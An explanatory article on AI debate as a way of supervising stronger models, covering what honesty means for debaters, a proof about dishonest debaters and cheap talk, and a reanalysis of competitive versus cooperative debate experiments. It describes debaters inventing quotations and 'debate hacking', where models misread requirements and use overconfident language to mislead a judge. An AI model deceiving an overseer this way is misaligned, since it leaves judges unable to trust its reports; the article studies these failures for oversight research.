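# Honesty in AI debate: whether debate needs honest debaters, and what dishonest ones do to the judge

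## What is AI debate, and what does it mean for a debater to be honest?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge reads the arguments and picks an answer. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (2018) by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who were then at OpenAI.

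People increasingly have to judge answers they could not have worked out themselves, and debate is meant to help with this problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, depends on such judgments. People score or rank a model's outputs, and training pushes the model toward the kind they preferred. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. When they can't, training rewards answers for sounding true, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

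Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can still do. For some tasks, such as labelling a picture, a person can show the machine what to do. For others, such as getting a robot to do a backflip, nobody can give a demonstration but anyone can recognise success. In still harder tasks, answers can have flaws too subtle for the supervisor to notice. A second AI system could point out such a flaw, but the supervisor may be unable to tell whether it is real, so the criticism itself needs a critic, and so on. Debate continues this process until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to check. They compare it to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if two copies of the program play on from that move to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score.

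### How a debate runs

In the 2018 version, both debaters see a question and each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The verdict is also the reward, and the game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Over many debates, training makes each debater better at winning. Both can be copies of one model, which then learns by playing against itself, as game-playing programs do. After training, users can ask a question and take the model's opening answer without watching a debate.

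The paper's worked example is the question "Where should I go on vacation?" The first debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the second, Bob, answers Bali. Bali is warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which the judge had not thought of. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one debater can't think of another statement that would change the judge's mind.

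Most of what the debaters could say about Alaska and Bali never comes up, including that Bali has nicer beaches and that Alaska is pleasant in summer. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. The path is informative only if both debaters choose their moves well. If they do, Bob's decision to let a point stand suggests that he had no good reply. For the same reason, a debater may not change answers partway through. If Alice responds to the Bali proposal with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she should lose, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska.

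All this rests on the central claim of "AI Safety via Debate", that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The paper presents this as an empirical matter, and it might hold for some questions and judges but fail for others.

Later researchers changed the format to suit their experiments. Michael and colleagues gave their debaters, most of them students from a university debate team, a science fiction story that the judge could not read, then assigned one debater the correct answer to a question about the story and the other a wrong answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did much the same with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Assigning the answers guarantees that every debate has a right side and a wrong side, so the experimenters can count how often the right side wins. It also forces one debater to defend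 a falsehood, which the 2018 game never does.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, uses a format in which Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob criticises her solution rather than defending a rival answer. A weaker model then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six of the eight votes are for "correct", Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The researchers tried two instructions for Bob: confirm correct solutions and attack only flaws that matter, or present the strongest case against the solution whatever its quality.

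### Consultancy, the usual comparison

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, researchers need to compare debate with a setup that has no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline for this called consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise, without telling the judge which. In their study, the consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, so that judges could read as much argument as in a debate.

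They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where an expert may be misleading the rater and there is no second expert to object. Consultancy also resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in roughly the position of a consultancy judge.

However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) warn in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant is made to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. A judge might do better ignoring such an adviser. The researchers therefore also measured how well the judge does alone, and ran an "open" consultancy in which the adviser picks which answer to defend. A study that reports only that debate beat consultancy shows that a possibly dishonest adviser does less harm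 when it has an opponent, but not whether the judge would have done as well alone.

### Three set-ups with one name

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield observe in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that much of the literature uses "multi-agent debate" for procedures that have little in common with the one above. Honesty means something different in each of these procedures.

The debate described so far is zero-sum debate before a judge, also called competitive debate. Each debater tries to win the judge's verdict, and one can win only if the other loses.

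The second kind has no judge, and the debaters aren't trying to win. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question separately, then showed each copy the others' answers and asked for an updated response. In one example, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first copy uses trial and error and gets a total of 225 gems. The second correctly computes 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading this, the first copy changes its answer to 560, still miscounting the emeralds, and a round later it accepts 595. On arithmetic problems, the procedure raised accuracy from 67% for a single model to about 82%.

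This is more a discussion than a debate. No copy gains anything by deceiving the others, but the group can still reach a wrong answer if its members agree too readily. Du and colleagues found the models "agreeable", and got better final answers from prompts that made them more stubborn. Wynn and colleagues, who decided the final answer by majority vote, saw models abandon correct answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning. On one set of common-sense questions, every group they tested scored lower after discussion than it would have by voting on its first answers.

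Cooperative debate brings back the judge but gives the debaters a different aim from competitive debate and some different rules for arguing. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, designed a version for checking whether a model's response contains an error. Two models first give their own verdicts, and if these differ, they debate. The prompt tells each debater to look for errors on both sides, adopt the other's valid points, name one way its own argument might fail, and state how confident it is. It still assigns each debater an answer to defend and tells it that the other will defend the alternative. A judge then reads the transcript and decides.

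### Three things called honesty

People who ask whether debate needs honest debaters may be asking about the honesty of the debater, its evidence, or the winning answer. One of these can be honest when another is not, and the experiments often use "honest" to describe the winning answer.

Honesty in the ordinary sense is a disposition not to deceive. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie, counts a model as lying when it states something that differs from what it believes in order to get someone to accept the statement as true. A model whose belief is false is inaccurate, which is a separate failing. A debater with false beliefs can therefore be honest and wrong, or can lie and happen to say something true.

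This definition is hard to apply because someone has to find out what *B* is. Researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings which statements it treats as true, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that they cannot always do this, and that honesty has no operational definition when they can't. A debate judge usually knows even less about *B*, because the judge sees only the transcript.

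Evidence is genuine if it exists and says what the debater reports, and a judge can often check that without knowing the debater's intentions. Khan and colleagues used a tool that compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and they told the judge to trust only those. In a game on OpenAI's page *AI safety via debate* (2018), two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. Either may lie, but each can reveal one pixel of the photograph, which the game guarantees is real. In both cases, the rules ensure that the judge has genuine evidence even if the debaters are dishonest. Irving and colleagues consider some guarantee of this kind essential. They write that two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals it.

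The third sense concerns the outcome: the correct answer wins. Much of the experimental vocabulary comes from this sense. Michael and colleagues use "honest debater" to mean the debater with the correct answer, whatever that person then does. In 8% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the debater on the correct side said something untrue and got caught. At least one debater on that side lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

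In the opposite case, a debater has the wrong answer but reports the evidence truthfully. This is quite ordinary, because some pieces of evidence favour the wrong answer. OpenAI illustrates this with a simpler image game, in which the debaters reveal pixels of a handwritten digit and the judge, a classifier trained to recognise digits, has to guess what it is. The digit is a 5, but Alice wants the judge to see a 6, so she reveals pixels along the bottom curve, where a 5 and a 6 look alike. She has been selective, but she has fabricated nothing, since every pixel she shows is in the image. Bob answers with pixels from the top right corner, where most sixes have none, and the judge gets it right.

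A debater who defends a wrong answer about a story claims both that a certain passage appears in the story and that the passage supports the answer. The first claim can be true even when the second is weak. Courtroom advocates work this way too, a comparison that Michael and colleagues also draw. On a strict reading of the definition in *The MASK Benchmark*, the debater may still be lying about the conclusion, since it is trying to make the judge believe something it doesn't believe. But a judge who knows that the experimenters assigned the answers can discount "my answer is right", because the debater was required to say it. An invented quotation is much harder to discount, unless the judge has a way to check it.

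### The two positions

Chen and colleagues consider honesty critical to debate's success. They argue that debaters must provide informative and truthful messages, but that a contest gives them no reason to, because each one wins by persuading the judge, whichever answer is correct. They report that some competitive debaters misread the task's requirements in their own favour and adopted an overconfident tone to sway the judge, which they call debate hacking. To address this, they tell the debaters to seek the truth together instead of competing, and they check the debaters' quotations.

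Irving and colleagues hope that competition between debaters will produce honesty. Under the heading "No one is forced to lie", they argue that debaters in their game are free to choose what they argue for, so that "There is no adversary rewarded for fooling the human". They hope for an honest equilibrium, where an equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. Both debaters would then try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can, since any lie would give the opponent a winning reply. They devote a later section to the question "Is honesty actually the best policy?"

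They also considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, which would make the game no longer zero-sum, but decided against it. They argue that nobody has a definition of honesty on which to base the reward, so two debaters rewarded together could settle on lies that agree with each other. Catching a lie requires an opponent who is rewarded for exposing it. Michael and colleagues make a similar point about replacing the advocates with a neutral investigator, as some legal systems do. An AI investigator would first need an incentive to seek the truth, and providing that incentive is the problem debate was supposed to solve.

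Both camps want real evidence, but they disagree about how to get truthful debaters. They also have somewhat different kinds of debate in mind. In the competitive debates that Chen and colleagues analyse, each debater has a fixed answer and wins only if the judge accepts it, so a debater that decides its answer is wrong can't admit this without losing. In the 2018 game, the debater could have opened with the other answer.

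## Why would dishonest debaters leave the judge no better off?

Chen and colleagues support their case against competitive debate with a mathematical argument about two debaters who hold fixed, opposing answers and care only about winning. They conclude that a judge who listens to such a pair can't count on doing any better than one who skips the debate. The result is Proposition 2.2 in the first version of their paper and Proposition 2.4 in the revised version. The proof is only a few lines long, so the result depends heavily on its assumptions.

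### What a message is worth to the judge

The question has two possible answers, 1 and 0. Alice argues for 1 and Bob for 0. Before the debate begins, the judge reads each debater's initial answer and reasoning, which the paper labels *X*₀. "No debate" means stopping there, so the judge still has more information than they would alone.

The judge in this model is an ideal statistician. It begins with a prior, which is its probability for answer 1 before reading anything, and updates by Bayes' rule. The log-likelihood ratio of a message measures how far that message should move the judge:

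log [ P(message if 1 is correct) ÷ P(message if 0 is correct) ]

A positive value favours answer 1 and a negative value favours answer 0. If the message is equally likely either way, the value is zero and the judge learns nothing. The judge adds the values for Alice's and Bob's messages to its starting log-odds (the logarithm of its probability for answer 1 divided by its probability for answer 0) and picks answer 1 if the total is positive. This sum is correct only if the two messages are independent once the answer is fixed. Real debaters reply to each other, but the proof doesn't rely on independence.

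Equation 3 in the first version looks wrong. It adds the prior to a starting value that already contains it, so a judge who should begin at 70% would begin at about 84%. This is probably a notation slip, because the paper's table of symbols defines the starting value without the prior, and with that definition the equation is correct. The revised version has a correct formula in the main text but still has the faulty one in the appendix, and the proof uses neither.

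The last quantity is *R*₀, the judge's error rate without the debate. Chen and colleagues define it as the lowest error rate anyone could achieve from *X*₀ alone. If the opening cases leave the judge 70% confident in answer 1, its best choice is answer 1, and *R*₀ is 30%.

### What honest debaters would add

Suppose the same judge must decide a debate about a text it cannot read. The debater on the true side finds a convincing genuine quotation 60% of the time. The debater on the false side finds one 10% of the time, since texts sometimes contain misleading passages. The two searches are independent. Both debaters are honest, so each shows a quotation if and only if it has found one.

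A quotation from Alice is then worth log(0.6 ÷ 0.1) = 1.79 in favour of answer 1, using natural logarithms. Her failure to produce one also tells the judge something: log(0.4 ÷ 0.9) = −0.81. Bob's values are the same with the signs reversed. The judge can see four things, with these probabilities:

| Who shows a quotation | Answer 1 is correct | Answer 0 is correct | Best verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
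| Alice only | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.012 | 1 |
| Bob only | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.028 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.162 | 0 |
| Both | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.042 | 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.252 | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.108 | 1 |

The judge picks the more likely answer in each row, so it is right with probability 0.378 + 0.162 + 0.042 + 0.252 = 0.834. Honest debate raises the judge's accuracy from 70% to 83.4%.

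The whole gain comes from the row where only Bob has a quotation. There the judge's log-odds fall from 0.85 to 0.85 − 0.81 − 1.79 = −1.75, so its confidence in answer 1 drops to about 15% and it changes its answer. In the other rows it gives the answer it would have given anyway.

### Why lying can cancel the gain

Now suppose both debaters always produce a quotation, inventing one when they have to, and the judge cannot tell invented quotations from genuine ones. The judge sees two quotations in every debate, whichever answer is correct, so the log-likelihood ratio of each is log(1 ÷ 1) = 0. The judge stays 70% confident in answer 1, picks it, and is right 70% of the time.

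Chen and colleagues prove the general version. In their setup, the judge chooses a rule for turning transcripts into verdicts, and the debaters then settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for a judge using that rule. The lowest error rate the judge can guarantee is exactly *R*₀.

The judge's error rate need not be higher than *R*₀, because the judge can ignore the debate and decide from *X*₀ alone. That gives an error rate of *R*₀ whatever the debaters do.

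To show that the judge can't guarantee a lower rate, Chen and colleagues argue that the debaters' messages may be independent of the truth. In the appendix they reason that debaters of unlimited ability will each present the most useful evidence they can for their assigned answer, and they conclude from this that the messages carry no information about which answer is correct. The main text of the revised version gives a better reason. Each debater's payoff depends only on the verdict, and the verdict depends only on what the judge has read, so neither debater has any reason to argue differently when its answer happens to be true. If the messages are independent of the truth, nobody can use them to beat *R*₀. (The proposition also assumes a limit on how far a single message can move the judge, but the proof never uses it.)

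### The link to cheap talk

This argument comes from the economics of cheap talk, in which an informed sender passes costless, uncheckable messages to a receiver who then acts. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's reports only roughly what it knows, and its messages can carry more information when the two have closer interests.

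*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of lecture slides, gives a small example. A quantity is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. The receiver wants to estimate it correctly, while the sender wants the estimate to be 3/16 too high. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because the sender wants an estimate of 3/16, and 1/4 is closer to that than 0 is. So the receiver can't rely on exact reports. But if 1/4 is likely enough compared with 0, and 3/4 compared with 1/2, the sender can still credibly say whether the quantity is in the lower or the upper half.

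Every cheap-talk game also has an equilibrium in which the messages mean nothing, which economists call the babbling equilibrium. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender gains nothing by making them informative, and if they are uninformative, the receiver is right to ignore them. This is true even when both parties want exactly the same thing. Sobel (2007), in lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*, adds that such games typically have several equilibria. So the existence of a babbling equilibrium is a weak objection to competitive debate, though it would be a stronger one if debate had no better equilibrium.

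If each debater always defends a fixed answer and their messages are cheap talk, no equilibrium leaves the judge better off. Wolitzky notes that a single sender who always wants the same one of two verdicts can convey nothing in any equilibrium. Adding an opponent doesn't change this, even if both debaters know the correct answer. Say Alice defends answer 1 and Bob defends answer 2. For any rule the judge might use, the debate is a zero-sum game, so Alice has a way of arguing that wins with at least some probability *v* whatever Bob does, and Bob has a way of arguing that holds her to *v*. Neither the available messages nor the payoffs depend on which answer is correct, so *v* doesn't either. In every equilibrium, the judge therefore picks answer 1 just as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

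This is stronger than what Chen and colleagues claim. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they write that competitive debate "reduces to a cheap-talk game", but in the body of the revised paper they call the proposition a worst-case statement. Competitive debate did inform the judge in experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues. Chen and colleagues reconcile this with their proposition by suggesting that those debaters reached an informative equilibrium. But if debate were pure cheap talk between debaters who know the answer, no informative equilibrium would exist. Either the debaters in those experiments weren't playing their best strategies, or some of what they sent to the judge wasn't cheap talk.

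A second sender can help in other games. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, study a decision maker with two perfectly informed but biased experts, and find that an expert consulted alone withholds substantial information. Wolitzky describes one remedy, in which the receiver responds to conflicting reports by taking an action that is bad for both senders, so both prefer to tell the truth. This can't work in a zero-sum debate, because any verdict that hurts Alice helps Bob. Another remedy, for decisions with several dimensions, is to have each sender report on a dimension in which it has no stake. This can't work either, because a choice between two answers has only one dimension, and both debaters have a stake in it.

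### When only one side lies

In the proposition, dishonest debaters leave an ideal judge exactly where it started, because the judge can always ignore them. Debate can push a judge toward wrong answers only if the judge believes things it shouldn't.

In a variant of the example, only the debater on the false side invents quotations. The judge trusts both debaters and keeps using the verdicts in the table, which were the best ones when both debaters were honest.

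If answer 1 is correct (70% of cases), Bob always shows a quotation. Alice has a genuine one 60% of the time, and the judge then sees both quotations and correctly picks answer 1. Otherwise it sees only Bob's and wrongly picks answer 0. If answer 0 is correct (30% of cases), Alice always shows a quotation, and the judge wrongly picks answer 1 whether or not Bob shows one too. Its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.42.

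So this judge does much worse with one honest debater than with two liars. When both debaters invent, their inventions cancel out and it falls back on its prior. When one debater holds back, nothing offsets the other's inventions. (The cancelling depends on the inventions being equally convincing. If Bob were the better forger, the judge might side with him every time and be right only 30% of the time.)

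Even occasional lying makes the judge less accurate. If the false side shows a quotation, real or invented, in a fraction *b* of debates, the trusting judge is right with probability 0.88 − 0.46*b*. Accuracy is 83.4% at *b* = 0.1 and 42% at *b* = 1. It drops below 70% once *b* passes about 0.39, which happens when the false side invents a quotation in roughly a third of the debates where it has no genuine one.

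An ideal judge who knew that only the false side invents quotations would do well against the same debaters. A liar always shows a quotation, so if only one debater shows one, that debater must be the liar and the judge should pick the other answer. If both show quotations, the judge should pick answer 1. This strategy would be right with probability 0.42 + 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.82, close to the judge's accuracy with honest debaters. But the judge would have to know who lies and how often, which is a lot to ask.

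One-sided honesty is also unstable when the judge trusts the debaters. When answer 1 is correct, an honest Alice loses the 40% of debates in which she finds no quotation, and she could win them by inventing one. If she does, both sides are lying and the judge is back at 70%.

Chen and colleagues accept that real judges are not ideal and attribute cases where debate does worse than a single model to judges' susceptibility to debate hacking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence on trust, using coding and logic tasks whose answers a program can check. On these tasks, debate helped only if the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In two pairings of models, the judge's verification rate fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined, and debate had no effect.

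### When the truth is easier to support

The weak point in the proof is the inference that if each debater presents the strongest case it can, the messages are independent of the truth. The best case for the true answer may well be stronger than the best case for a false one. If the debate is about a book, for example, no amount of skill at arguing can add a supporting sentence that the book lacks.

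In the example, if both debaters are as eager to win as before but the judge can check every quotation against the text and disregard any that isn't there, inventing quotations becomes pointless. Each debater still shows a genuine quotation whenever it has one, because doing so can only help its side. The judge is back at 83.4%, even though both debaters would have been willing to lie. Wolitzky makes the same distinction in defining the field. In cheap talk, where the proposition holds, the set of messages a sender can send does not depend on the truth, while in models of verifiable information it does.

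The independence can also break when the judge checks nothing. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses such a judge, who takes each piece of evidence at face value without considering that the debater selected it. Debaters can always find something to say for either answer. Each piece of evidence for a false answer adds 1 to the judge's score for that answer, while each piece for the true answer adds 1 + λ. Lambda (λ) measures how much easier the truth is to support, and it can be negative.

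As in the 2018 game, the debaters choose their own answers. They answer in turn, each having heard the earlier answers. If they all agree, there is no debate and the judge must accept their answer. A debater mainly wants the judge to choose it, but may also care slightly whether the judge ends up right.

With two debaters, two possible answers and enough rounds to overcome the judge's prior, both debaters give the true answer if λ is positive and the false answer if it is negative, even if they would slightly prefer the judge to choose the other one. A debater who disagrees and defends the answer that is harder to support will lose, whereas one who agrees has an even chance of being chosen. The same holds for any even number of debaters, provided λ and their preferences about the judge are small enough. With an odd number, one answer always has more debaters presenting evidence for it, which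 outweighs a small λ. The debaters then all tell the truth if they slightly prefer the judge to be right, and all lie if they slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

Sornwanee's debaters are as self-interested as those in the proposition, and the judge is more gullible, yet the outcome can be reliably true. It can also be reliably false, which never happens with an ideal judge. Which outcome occurs depends on whether the true answer to the question is the easier one to argue for. Irving and colleagues assumed something similar, that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

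### The comparison with cooperative debate

Chen and colleagues then argue that cooperative debate does at least as well as competitive debate, and strictly better whenever the messages carry information (Proposition 2.3 in the first version, 2.8 in the revised one). They assume that each cooperative debater tries to maximise the mutual information between its message and the correct answer, or how much the message reduces uncertainty about that answer. The judge can still ignore the messages, so its error rate is at most *R*₀, and informative messages should lower it.

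Chen and colleagues evaluate competitive debate at the equilibrium that is worst for the judge, but cooperative debate at the best one. The revised version keeps this difference.

Cooperative debaters would also do badly in a worst-case test, because mutual information does not measure truthfulness. Two debaters who always name the wrong answer score as highly as two who always name the right one, since anyone who knew their code could work out the truth from it. A judge who believed the debaters naming the wrong answer would be wrong every time. Whatever rule the judge adopts, some code makes listening no better than ignoring the debate, because averaged over all possible codes, the messages give the judge no information. The worst cooperative equilibrium therefore also has an error rate of at least *R*₀. Language models told to cooperate are unlikely to always name the wrong answer, but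 that is an observation about how models behave. A fair comparison would allow similar observations about competitive debaters, such as that they sometimes have quotations the judge can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a debate protocol succeeds only if every equilibrium of the game leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Neither format meets that standard under Chen and colleagues' assumptions.

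The claim that any information makes cooperation strictly better is also too strong, because information improves accuracy only when it can change the verdict. Suppose the judge in the example hears only from Alice, who is honest. If she finds a quotation, the judge's confidence in answer 1 rises from 70% to 93%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 51%. The judge picks answer 1 either way, so it is still right 70% of the time. In the main text of the revised version, Chen and colleagues use this condition for their result on debates that aim at consensus, but not for the one on cooperative debate.

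The largest assumption is that the debaters want to inform the judge. The mathematics assigns them that goal, but in practice Chen and colleagues ask for it in a prompt. One of their instructions tells debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, which they describe as "approximating the honest-debater assumption". For future work, they suggest training debaters on information gain instead of persuasion. A trainer could calculate that reward for questions with known answers, but would have to hope that the debaters keep informing the judge when nobody knows the answer.

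## What happened when competitive and cooperative debate were compared?

Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models check other models' work for errors. They instructed the debaters either to win or to seek the truth together, then compared the judge's verdicts with human labels. Cooperative debate scored higher in every line-up they tried. But the two procedures differed in more than the debaters' aims, and the largest gaps in score come mostly from a difference that has little to do with honesty.

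### The experiment

The responses to be checked came from RealMistake, a benchmark that Kamoi and colleagues published in 2024. It covers three tasks: writing a maths word problem that meets a list of requirements, checking whether the available evidence supports the claims in a sentence, and deciding whether a factual question is answerable. Each task has 140 responses from GPT-4 and 160 from Llama 2. About 62% of the GPT-4 responses and about 80% of the Llama 2 responses contain an error.

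The debaters were six models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Debates lasted two rounds. The judge was the same model as the first debater and could read the task and the response. It therefore had all the information the debaters had, whereas debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters.

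The competitive version follows a design by Kenton and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also tested each model alone, and a rule they call Ensemble, which uses the two models' answer if they agree and picks one of their answers at random if they disagree.

They score each method by precision (*P*), the share of flagged responses that really contain an error, and recall (*R*), the share of errors that the method flags. A single formula combines the two:

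F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) *PR* ÷ (β²*P* + *R*)

Setting β = 1 gives the F1 score, which weighs precision and recall equally, and β = 2 gives the F2 score, which favours recall. The researchers emphasise F2 because they care most about catching every error.

### What the cooperative debaters do

In cooperative debate, the models don't argue if their first verdicts agree, and that verdict becomes the final answer. If the verdicts differ, the prompt specifies in detail what each turn must contain.

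The debater has to name two to four checks that could settle the question, such as whether the response breaks a stated requirement. It runs each check on both positions and reports whether each passes. It supports its claims with quotations from the task. It also states the opponent's strongest correct point and either accepts it or explains its limits. It ends its turn with a one-clause self-audit, a verdict and a confidence between 0 and 1. A debater can apparently concede in the verdict, because the prompt also tells debaters to converge on the best-supported conclusion.

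Software marks exact quotations as verified, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment. This part of the protocol doesn't depend on cooperation, since Chen and colleagues took it from Kenton and colleagues, who study contests. But a debater who wants to win has little reason to admit a weakness or adopt the other side's point.

### Debate hacking in the transcripts

The paper illustrates debate hacking with a maths word problem written by a model, which the judge has to check against a list of requirements. In the competitive debate, the debaters use confident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed", which mislead the judge. In the cooperative debate, each debater supplies evidence that the other missed, and the judge reaches the right verdict.

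Chen and colleagues count misread requirements as fake evidence, which they list as a fault alongside overconfident claims. The first version of their paper also lists fallacious arguments. The revised version replaces these with redundancy, where debaters repeat each other's arguments almost word for word, but describes it as a fault of debates that aim at consensus. When the researchers scored transcripts against a rubric, fake evidence and overconfidence were the main faults in the competitive debates, and all the faults were less common in the cooperative ones.

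Checking quotations can't do much about these faults. A debater can quote a requirement exactly but misstate what it requires, and the software will still mark the quotation as verified. Readers also can't tell from a transcript whether the debater misread the requirement on purpose. The evidence isn't genuine in either case, because the requirement doesn't mean what the debater claims, but the debater is dishonest only if the misreading was deliberate.

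### The scores

GPT-4o-mini averages 74.85 F1 over the three tasks when it works alone on the GPT-4 responses. When it debates Llama-3.1-70B competitively and also acts as judge, the average falls to 61.09. Cooperative debate between the same two models gives 76.29.

If Llama speaks first and judges instead, competitive debate scores 73.43, only slightly below the 74.75 Llama scores alone. Cooperative debate scores 76.24. The same two models are debating, so dishonest debaters can't fully explain the drop to 61.09, and a good deal depends on which model judges.

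The worst result comes from GPT-4o-mini judging a competitive debate between itself and DeepSeek-R1. It averages 32.28, while the cooperative version averages 76.77.

### Most of the loss is missed errors

Chen and colleagues report that competitive debate cuts recall sharply. F1 and F2 together show by how much, because the formula for the two scores can be solved for recall:

3 ÷ *R* = 5 ÷ F2 − 2 ÷ F1

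For the debate between GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, this gives a recall of 34% on the maths task, 19% on fact verification and 11% on answerability. GPT-4o-mini alone has a recall of 98%, 88% and 78%. On the maths task, where 87 of the 140 responses contain an error, the scores correspond to exact counts:

| Method (maths task, GPT-4 responses) | Errors found, of 87 | Good responses wrongly flagged, of 53 | Correct verdicts, of 140 |
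|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 94 (67%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 112 (80%) |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, competitive | 57 | 27 | 83 (59%) |
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama, cooperative | 87 | 48 | 92 (66%) |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, competitive | 30 | 4 | 79 (56%) |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, cooperative | 84 | 32 | 105 (75%) |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, random pick if they disagree | 80 | 30 | 103 (74%) |
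| Always answer "error" | 87 | 53 | 87 (62%) |

After a competitive debate with DeepSeek-R1, the judge accepts nearly every response. It misses 57 errors and raises only four false alarms. GPT-4o-mini on its own flags too many responses, 129 of the 140.

The scoring penalises these two faults very differently. Answering "error" every time would average about 77 F1 and 89 F2 over the three tasks. No cooperative line-up averages more than 86.3 F2, and only two of the eight are clearly above 77 F1. In the debates between GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the cooperative version beats the competitive one by 24 points of F2 on the maths task, but by only nine correct verdicts out of 140. The cooperative judge found every error because it flagged 135 of the 140 responses.

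With DeepSeek-R1, the cooperative judge does much better than the competitive one on every measure. DeepSeek-R1 alone gets more of the maths responses right than the cooperative debate (112 against 105), but has a lower F2. On answerability, the cooperative debate does slightly better, with 88 correct verdicts against 83 for DeepSeek-R1 alone.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the competitive judge accepts so many bad responses because DeepSeek-R1 is the better debater and defeats its opponent. But QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, finds 76 of the 87 maths errors when working alone and only 46 when it judges a competitive debate between itself and the small Mistral-7B. If the first debater always argued the same side, debating skill can't explain both results, because in one of the two pairings the stronger model would have been arguing that the response contained an error, and the judge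 often rejected its case.

### What the comparison isolates

Cooperative debaters argue only when they disagree, a rule that matters a great deal and that the competitive debaters evidently did not have. On the maths task, GPT-4o-mini alone finds 85 of the 87 errors and DeepSeek-R1 alone finds 74, so both find at least 72 of the same errors. If their agreement had settled those cases, the competitive judge would have found at least 72 errors, but it found 30. The competitive format therefore made one model argue "no error" about dozens of responses that both had recognised as faulty, and the judge believed it in at least 42 of those cases.

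Leaving settled questions undebated could account for most of cooperative debate's advantage over competitive debate in these line-ups. The random-pick rule, which involves no debate, averages 75.57 F1 for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, about one point below cooperative debate and 43 points above competitive debate. For GPT-4o-mini and Llama, the rule averages 74.25, compared with 76.29 for cooperative debate and 61.09 for competitive debate.

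This is still a fair criticism of competitive debate with assigned answers, because that format forces a model to defend a claim it would have rejected. It doesn't apply to Irving and colleagues' 2018 game, where both debaters are allowed to give the same answer.

Another experiment in the revised paper comes closer to comparing the instructions alone. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini debate a copy of itself. With GPT-4o-mini also as judge, cooperative debate had an average F2 of 80.9 and competitive debate 61.2. The cooperative average fell to 74.4 when Mistral-7B was the judge, so many cooperative debates must have taken place, even though two copies should nearly always agree at the start and leave nothing to debate. The cooperative instructions therefore seem to help in their own right, though again mainly by making the judge more likely to flag. On the maths task, the scores correspond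 to 88 correct verdicts for cooperative debate and 85 for competitive debate. GPT-4o-mini working alone beat both formats, with an average F2 of 82.2.

The parts of the prompt meant to keep the evidence honest add little to the score. When the researchers removed the quotation check, the confidence statement and the self-audit together, the average F2 fell only from 86.26 to 85.58, and F2 on answerability rose. They conclude that the cooperative aim accounts for most of the improvement over competitive debate, because 85.58 is still far above competitive debate's 57.34. However, their other figures for this test match the setup with Llama as the judge, where competitive debate scores 80.22. Measured against that score, the remaining advantage is about five points rather than 28.

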